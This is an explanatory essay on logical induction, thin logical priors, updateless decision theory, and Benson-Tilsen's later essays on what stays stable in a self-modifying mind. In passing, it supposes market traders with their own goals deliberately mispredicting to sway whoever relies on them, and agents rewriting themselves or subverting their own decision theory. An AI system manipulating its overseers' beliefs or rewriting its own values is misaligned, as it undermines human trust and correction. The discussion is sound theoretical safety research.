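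The *market maker* sets today's prices, taking into account the firm's order, which itself depends on those prices. It uses a rule that adds to each sentence's price the number of shares the firm would buy, or subtracts the number it would sell, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. The orders vary continuously with the prices, so the adjusted prices do too, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. If the firm would still buy shares of a sentence at those prices, the sentence's price must already be $1, and if it would sell, the price must be $0, so neither trade can make money. For example, if the firm would buy 0.7 − p shares of a sentence at price p, the price settles at $0.70 and the firm doesn't trade.

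A computer may not be able to write down the fixed point exactly, so it searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. These gains add up to at most $1 over all days, so neither the firm nor any single trader exploits the market.

### Properties of the prices

Most of the paper's other theorems have the same kind of proof, which describes a trader that would profit if the theorem were false. The simplest example is *Convergence*, which states that the price of every sentence approaches a limit. If a price kept moving between $0.40 and $0.60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.

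These limits form a coherent distribution. For a sentence that PA can neither prove nor refute, the limit lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of such a sentence fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share at $0.50, another at $0.25, another at $0.125 and so on, never spending more than $1 in total. There is always a plausible world in which the sentence is true and all the shares pay, so the trader's possible worth would be unlimited.

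Logical inductors have both abilities that MIRI's researchers had been trying to combine. They satisfy all three conditions of inductive coherence. In the example of the slow program, the prices of "it outputs 0", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" come to add up to about $1 before anyone can run the program. Logical inductors also provably learn frequencies. Suppose PA can prove or refute each statement in an easily listed sequence, a fraction p of the statements are true, and no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subsequence with a different fraction. Then the price of the nth statement on day n approaches p. That gives 10% for a remote digit of pi and log₁₀(2) for the Benford sequence, provided the digits are that hard to predict.

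A logical inductor also has accurate beliefs about its own prices. If the price of φₙ on day n is clearly between 0.6 and 0.7, then for large n the inductor is nearly certain of this on the same day. The self-reflective distribution of Eisenstat and Benson-Tilsen needed a halting oracle, and its base theory could prove almost nothing specific about it. A logical inductor is an ordinary program, so PA can prove what its prices are, but its beliefs about itself are only approximately right.

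Approximation also avoids paradoxes of self-reference. Let χₙ be the statement that its own price on day n is below $0.80. As n grows, the price approaches $0.80 and stays so close to it that no efficient trader can predict whether it will be below $0.80.

The theorem about later beliefs is roughly that a logical inductor gives φ a probability of at least about p when it supposes that it will later give φ a probability above p. Its current probability for a statement also comes to match the probability it expects to give later. The theorem has to blur the cutoff at p slightly because some statements refer to their own probabilities. Suppose χ states that the inductor will later give χ a probability below 0.5. Learning that this probability will be 0.5 or more would then show that χ is false, so the inductor should not defer to its later self.

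If PA is consistent, a logical inductor comes to believe that PA has no proof of a contradiction shorter than f(n) symbols, for any computable function f, however fast it grows. But it never becomes certain that PA is consistent, because PA cannot prove its own consistency.

Garrabrant and colleagues listed seventeen properties that they or earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They designed the algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more follow. They take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning about logic is. The evidence is stronger than if they had written all twelve properties into the definition, though several of the properties hold only in the limit.

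### Limits of the theory

These theorems put no limit on how long learning takes. Learning something "in a timely manner" means that from some day N onwards, the price of the nth statement on day n is close to the right value, but N can be any size. The pressure on prices can be very slow. The trader in the example above had gained only $1.60 by day 65,536 and would have to wait until day 2^65,536 for its next $0.40. Other traders could profit faster, but the definition does not require them to profit by any particular date.

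The paper also proves that changing the prices on finitely many days never stops a sequence from being a logical inductor. You could set every price to zero for the first trillion days and the criterion would still hold. The criterion therefore doesn't constrain the probability of a single conjecture on a given date. One of the paper's opening examples of an unproved conjecture is the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and the AI model Claude proved in November 2026, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). If a deductive process now included that proof, an inductor's price for the hypothesis would have to approach $1, but the criterion would still allow any price on any given day before the proof.

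The algorithm is also too slow to be practical. The market maker goes through possible lists of prices one by one and checks each against every combination of truth values for the sentences in the firm's order. Thirty sentences have more than a billion combinations. "Logical Induction" calls the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm also cannot decide which questions are worth its computing time.

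No computable method can both have coherent beliefs in the limit and become certain of a general statement about numbers once it has checked every case, though both are natural things to want. If a general statement is true but PA cannot prove it, a logical inductor stays uncertain of it forever.

### Later assessments and universal inductors

*Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work on AI safety, presents logical induction as one answer to logical uncertainty. It contrasts logical induction with agents that search for proofs, which can only tell whether they have found a proof within their search limit.

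*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026), a philosophy paper, strengthens the result that no program can compute a coherent distribution over PA. It shows that a program cannot even produce lower bounds that rise towards the right probabilities, or upper bounds that fall towards them. A program can produce estimates that eventually converge, but you never know how close they are. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel regard such a distribution as useless for finite beings. They point out that statisticians also rely on results about the limit, but usually know something about how fast their estimates converge.

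Mercier and colleagues do not discuss logical induction, but their objection applies to it because its limiting prices are a distribution of this type. A defender could reply that the daily prices matter more than the limit, and that they reflect patterns long before the proofs are found. This is an improvement on an algorithm that only converges, but nobody can tell whether day N has come, so the complaint about missing rates of convergence still applies. Mercier and colleagues end their paper by asking for a computable function that learns logical facts without knowing them all from the start, and the daily prices of a logical inductor are a reasonable candidate.

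The paper defines a logical inductor relative to a deductive process for a particular theory, such as PA, though this may not be the right object to build its theory around. It also proves that conditioning a logical inductor's prices on a new axiom gives a logical inductor for the enlarged theory. You can therefore start with an inductor over an empty theory, called a *universal inductor* or *universal Garrabrant inductor*, and condition on PA's axioms to get an inductor for PA.

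There is a good case for making the universal inductor central, because a single set of starting beliefs then works for every consistent theory, and theorems become another kind of evidence that the reasoner can take into account or set aside. The paper's main presentation builds the theorems into the market's rules, which makes it harder to ask what the reasoner would have believed without them.

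Conditional prices can be absurd early on, however. In the paper's example, an inductor that has not yet learned how "and" works prices "φ and ψ" at $0.12 on day 17, but ψ alone at $0.01. Dividing the first price by the second gives φ a probability of 1,200% if ψ is true. The definition caps such values at 100%, and the theorem guarantees that conditional prices eventually become sensible, but again gives no date by which this happens.

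## Does logical induction tell an agent how to choose, and how does the unsolved part return in the later essays?

A logical inductor supplies the kind of probabilities that Dai's "mathematical intuition subroutine" was meant to produce. But to choose between actions, an agent also has to know what would happen if it took each one, including those it will reject. The inductor's conditional prices are a poor guide to this, because once it assigns a probability near zero to the agent taking some action, its estimates of what would follow from that action have little support.

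Benson-Tilsen's index of decision theory posts includes a proposal for doing better, based on ideas from Benson-Tilsen, Garrabrant and possibly others. It trains a universal inductor on the consequences of actions that similar agents took earlier. There is a series of agents, one for each day, and each chooses a single action:

1. Each trader receives a possible action as an input and returns the trades it would make if today's agent took that action.
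2. The market turns these trades into prices, which gives a separate set of beliefs for each action.
3. The agent calculates its expected utility under each set of beliefs and takes the action that scores highest.
4. When the algorithm later works out how much each trader can still afford to lose, it counts only the trades made for the actions that agents really took.

The post calls this a natural baseline but says it would probably suffer from spurious counterfactuals. The problem seems to come from the fourth step. Suppose that in the 5-and-10 problem the richest traders forecast a payoff of 0 for the 10-action. The agent then takes the 5-action, so the algorithm never scores that forecast. Traders who correctly forecast 10 earn nothing for it, and the next agent may get the same bad forecast.

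The index also lists "Desiderata for decision theory", a set of requirements for a theory of optimal choice by agents with limited computing power. It is in Benson-Tilsen's own repository, which suggests but doesn't prove that he wrote it. Another entry is titled "A failed attempt at Updatelessness using Universal Inductors". Updatelessness turned out to be the harder problem, because even an agent with good forecasts for every action can come into conflict with its later self.

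### When learning changes what an agent cares about

Dai's coin example, in which the agent is asked to pay $100 on heads and can receive $10,000 on tails, is now usually called *counterfactual mugging*. Before the toss, being an agent that pays has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. An agent that updates on seeing heads refuses to pay, so before the toss it has a reason to rewrite itself.

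In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen describes this as a change in what the agent cares about. Before the toss, it is willing to lose money in the heads world to gain money in the tails world. After seeing heads, it gives the tails world no weight, much as if someone had changed its utility function. The agent's observations always fit many possible worlds, so it always has to decide how much weight to give each one. This counts against the reply that the agent only ever cared about the real world and has now found out which world that is. Benson-Tilsen calls these weights a "caring measure" and sees no obvious way to separate them into fixed values and changing beliefs.

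UDT solves the problem for coin flips. The later agent chooses its policy using the same prior as the earlier agent, and it pays, so the earlier agent no longer has this reason to rewrite the later one.

The problem is harder when the predictor uses a mathematical fact, such as the 10^100th binary digit of pi, asking for $100 if the digit is 0 and paying $10,000 if it is 1. An agent that has not computed the digit gives each possibility 50% and again values paying at $4,950. If an agent assigns probability p to the digit being 1, paying is worth 10,000p − 100(1 − p) dollars, which is negative when p is below about 1%. An agent that has computed the digit and found a 0 will therefore refuse.

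To pay, the agent needs a prior that does not learn the digit. Benson-Tilsen explains that a universal inductor does learn it, even though it isn't given any theorems. Suppose we condition the inductor on enough axioms of PA to define pi, perhaps the first thousand, and ask about the digit. On day 10 it can't do much better than 50%. By day 10^100 its answer is close to 0 or 1, even though we are conditioning on the same axioms, because the traders have had time to compute the digit and have traded on the result.

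This learning is hidden inside the traders. Once a computation has returned 0, we can't get a reasonable answer from the inductor about what it would have believed if the result had been 1. So we can't simply remove the digit from its beliefs before using them to choose a policy.

### What a thin prior would have to do

A *thin logical prior* would be a set of starting beliefs that an agent could compute more and more precisely without absorbing new logical facts. Benson-Tilsen credits Jessica Taylor with the name and with an earlier, crisper statement of the problem. He sets out four requirements:

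- Further computation must not make the prior penalise worlds for violating a logical fact. Some leakage might be acceptable if the resulting agent is still reflectively stable.
- The prior must know, in some sense, what the consequences of different policies are.
- It must let the agent take advantage of the results of long computations.
- It should be "thin, not small".

A *small* prior is a finite set of beliefs that the agent computes once, for example by stopping the inductor on day 10. The agent then uses these beliefs to choose which computations to run next, and the results determine what it does after that. This is close to what MIRI's researchers called "Son of X", the agent that an agent X would turn itself into. Such an agent is stable, but only trivially. We can say only that it does whatever seemed best at one early moment. Benson-Tilsen would still accept a small prior if we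 understood it well enough and it could learn from later computations.

On MIRI's forum, one commenter defended Son of X by arguing that if we trust X's decisions, we should also trust its decision to replace itself, and that if we don't, we are in trouble anyway. Another worried that if the first stage is too short, the agent may commit itself to something terrible based on poor guesses, and that if it is too long, the agent will already know the facts it needed to ignore. Competing AI developers could even race to shorten the first stage so that their own AI commits first.

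The first two requirements for a thin prior conflict, because the consequences of a policy are logical facts. Benson-Tilsen asks, "how can you meta-think without doing any actual thinking?" He compares the problem to finding a maximum entropy prior in ordinary probability theory, which uses all the information given and adds none. No one had an equivalent for the results of computations. The prior may contain some logical facts from the start. The agent will not pay in muggings that depend on those facts, but this creates no conflict between its earlier and later decisions because it never believed anything else.

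Benson-Tilsen also left open what mathematical object a thin prior would be. The simplest candidate is a probability distribution over infinite strings of 0s and 1s, each giving a truth value to every sentence. A more general candidate takes a list of computational results and returns a best guess about a world where the computations have those results. Under the ordinary rule for conditional probability, adding a result ψ to the list would change the probability of φ to P(φ and ψ)/P(ψ). The general version doesn't have to obey this rule, which leaves room for causal counterfactuals, where supposing that something happened need not change our beliefs about its causes.

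The first commenter on the post thought the hidden learning was important but wanted to study it as a problem about belief alone. Some traders might have goals of their own and make bad predictions on purpose to influence whoever relies on the market. That could give us reason to distrust an inductor's prices even after it had run long enough to learn every logical fact we know. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this version was probably more broadly useful, but the version about choice also appealed to him because of an apparent paradox. He naturally thought of what an agent cares about as fixed, yet an agent has to learn logical facts, and learning them changes the caring measure. He wondered whether this meant maximising expected utility was wrong.

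The two also discussed whether the problem has a mathematical answer. Benson-Tilsen suspected that a good thin prior might depend partly on human judgement, because counterfactuals may be partly subjective. The commenter agreed, but thought it should be possible to find a thin prior that was at least "not actively bad".

### Does an agent need to be updateless about mathematics?

A later post, *Doubts about Updatelessness*, questions whether agents should ignore logical facts. In its version of the mugging, the predictor pays $2 if a distant digit of pi is 1 and asks for $1 if it is 0. A universal inductor that has run for long enough and seen enough of the earlier digits already knows the distant one. If the digit is 1, the agent adopts a policy of paying when asked, collects $2, and is never asked to pay. If the digit is 0, the agent refuses and loses nothing, while an agent that always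 pays would lose $1.

This only works if the agent in the predictor's imagined scenario also knows the true digit. One would expect that agent to compute a different digit, since the digit is different there. But the traders in a universal inductor use every efficient method. Some calculate pi in encrypted form, and others keep checking their work for errors. To fool them all consistently, the predictor would have to change more and more of mathematics. If it changes only the calculations it can recognise, an agent that hides its calculation well may be paid while a more transparent one is not. The post concludes that the problem is unfair, and that it has more to do with controlling the predictor's computation than with caring about impossible worlds.

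The same post argues that an agent should learn whatever the predictor holds fixed before it chooses a policy. Suppose the mugging depends on a random bit, and the agent may first look at a second bit that matches it 75% of the time. Always paying earns ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50 on average. Looking first and paying only when the second bit is 1 earns ½ × (¾ × $2 − ¼ × $1) = $0.625. Looking is better, provided the second bit stays the same in the scenario the predictor considers. This weakens the case for a prior that ignores as much as possible, though the agent still has to know what the predictor will hold fixed.

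The 2024 post *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* objects that updateless agents may fail to learn. Suppose the predictor comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. An agent using UDT pays every time, since by its prior each payment is as good a deal as the first. After 100 weeks, it has paid $10,000 for the sake of a coin toss outcome that never happened.

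Strange possibilities in the prior can also distort the agent's choices. Suppose the prior gives a 50% chance to a world ruled by lizards who reward agents for updating on what they see. An agent using UDT might then refuse every counterfactual mugging on Earth for the sake of rewards in the lizard world, even though it will never meet the lizards. A narrower prior could prevent this, but an agent needs a broad one to learn what kind of world it is in.

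A defender of updatelessness can answer that an agent that updates has an incentive to rewrite itself. The post replies that nobody has proved UDT free of this incentive. An agent with a broad and foolish prior might well rewrite itself out of ignorance. This seriously challenges the argument for thin priors, which assumes that being updateless about logic would make an agent more stable. The post favours a compromise in which an agent eventually updates on some things, but gives no general rule for which ones.

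### The essays on minds that keep learning

In 2023, under the username tsvibt, Benson-Tilsen published a series of essays about minds that keep acquiring new ideas. They contain no theorems, and he describes them as closer to research notes than exposition. *The voyage of novelty* (tsvibt, 2023) starts from the fact that people want advanced AI because it could understand things they don't. Some of what an AI learns is easy to keep safe. For example, AlphaZero's chess moves can be beyond any human's understanding, but it only plays a narrow kind of game. Science is different because it keeps changing how the scientist thinks, and nobody can specify in advance where it will lead.

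*Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-systemic novelty* (tsvibt, 2023) mentions logical induction by name. The essay sorts new ideas by how closely they fit into the mind that acquires them. If the mind were a language, a new word would join the existing words, a change in grammar would affect the whole language, scientific jargon would form a partly separate system, and a foreign language would remain outside. Benson-Tilsen places Solomonoff's method of prediction at the least integrated end of this range, because it does little more with a new predictor than compare its success with that of the others. He places logical inductors nearby, with "a little more integration".

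That is a brief but direct link to his work at MIRI. A reader may also see a resemblance to the problem of thin priors, where a trader's knowledge reaches the market only through its trades and its reasoning stays hidden. Benson-Tilsen does not make that comparison in the essay.

In *A strong mind continues its trajectory of creativity* (tsvibt, 2023), he argues that a very capable mind can't easily stop learning while it works. Even applying an old idea to a new case takes some invention. A chess player who knows to bring pieces out early still has to work out how this applies when the best move blocks a bishop. Early scribes who combined existing signs to record one more word were also gradually creating a new script.

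The essay acknowledges that engineers can stop training a neural network and still use it. A commenter argued that current networks do a lot of reasoning and then discard it, so working without lasting learning may be more natural than Benson-Tilsen thought. He replied that language models perform some tasks without doing the things that make humans smart, even when the results are good.

### What survives in a changing mind

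The demand for reflective stability reappears in *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* (tsvibt, 2023), where Benson-Tilsen writes that properties of a mind "that aren't stable under reflection are likely to be changed". He compares a growing mind to Neurath's ship, which has to stay afloat while its parts are changing. The decision theory is one of the parts that may change, and an agent that adopts a different one may behave very differently even if it keeps its goal. Because the decision theory strongly influences what the agent does, any process in the mind that is trying to achieve something has a reason to interfere with it.

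Benson-Tilsen allows that an observer may still know something general about such a mind. We might not know whether it will believe a statement P, but we could be confident that its probabilities for P and not-P will add up to about 1. Logical inductors provably acquire this sort of property. In the essay, however, he treats even such regularities as provisional, because many parts of the mind have to work together to maintain them.

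Benson-Tilsen no longer assumes that the stable part will be a formal component such as a prior or a utility function. *Fundamental question* (tsvibt, 2023) asks what within a mind determines its effects on the world, and how someone outside the mind could use that to specify those effects. Whatever determines the effects would have to remain stable when the mind modifies itself, whereas anything merely "hardwired" tends to get changed eventually. It might be a virtue the mind holds to, or something like parliamentary deliberation, in which no single part is in charge. He mentions studies of decision theory as one source of the intuition that a small part of a mind can control its overall effects, but accepts that there may be no such part.

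He put the argument more briefly in June 2024. A highly capable mind changes deeply, and only what actively persists will survive those changes. So anyone who wants an AI to keep a property, such as being safe, has to understand what makes properties last. He considered the older research on decision theory and reflection, led by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, relevant to this, but described his own argument as simpler and more radical. He wrote that the failure of that research was no reason just to try something else, because the basic problem remained.

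This is his clearest statement about how the two periods are connected, but it concerns the research programme as a whole. It is a plausible inference that the problem of thin priors in particular led him to the later argument, since both concern what can stay the same in an agent that keeps learning. But the thin-prior problem is a specific conflict between earlier and later beliefs, while the 2024 argument covers any property of any sufficiently capable mind, which makes it harder to test. Thomas Kwa, another AI safety researcher, objected that the argument was too unclear to analyse.

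Benson-Tilsen has since left alignment research and co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which Doom Debates describes as working towards human germline engineering. But he defended the same idea in the comments on Cole Wyeth's *We are confused about agency* (2026). Wyeth thinks existing theories already explain a good deal about agents, and that there may be no elegant theory of agents with limited computing power. He counts logical induction among the reasonably good concepts for discussing self-improving systems. He says that even agents built on sound theory tend to become opaque as they run, but he sees this as a problem of communicating with a particular agent, which a general theory of agency need not solve.

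Wyeth also pointed out that designing one thing that works predictably is often easier than checking whether an arbitrary thing works. Benson-Tilsen conceded that we may not need to understand all minds, or even most of them. But he still thought that a core theory should describe whatever is stable when a mind modifies itself, and that anything a mind tends to modify away is probably not part of that core. He used himself as evidence that some things can be stable. He expected to change radically in the long run, but thought he could decide now never to torture anyone pointlessly, and that if left to himself he would never go back on that decision.
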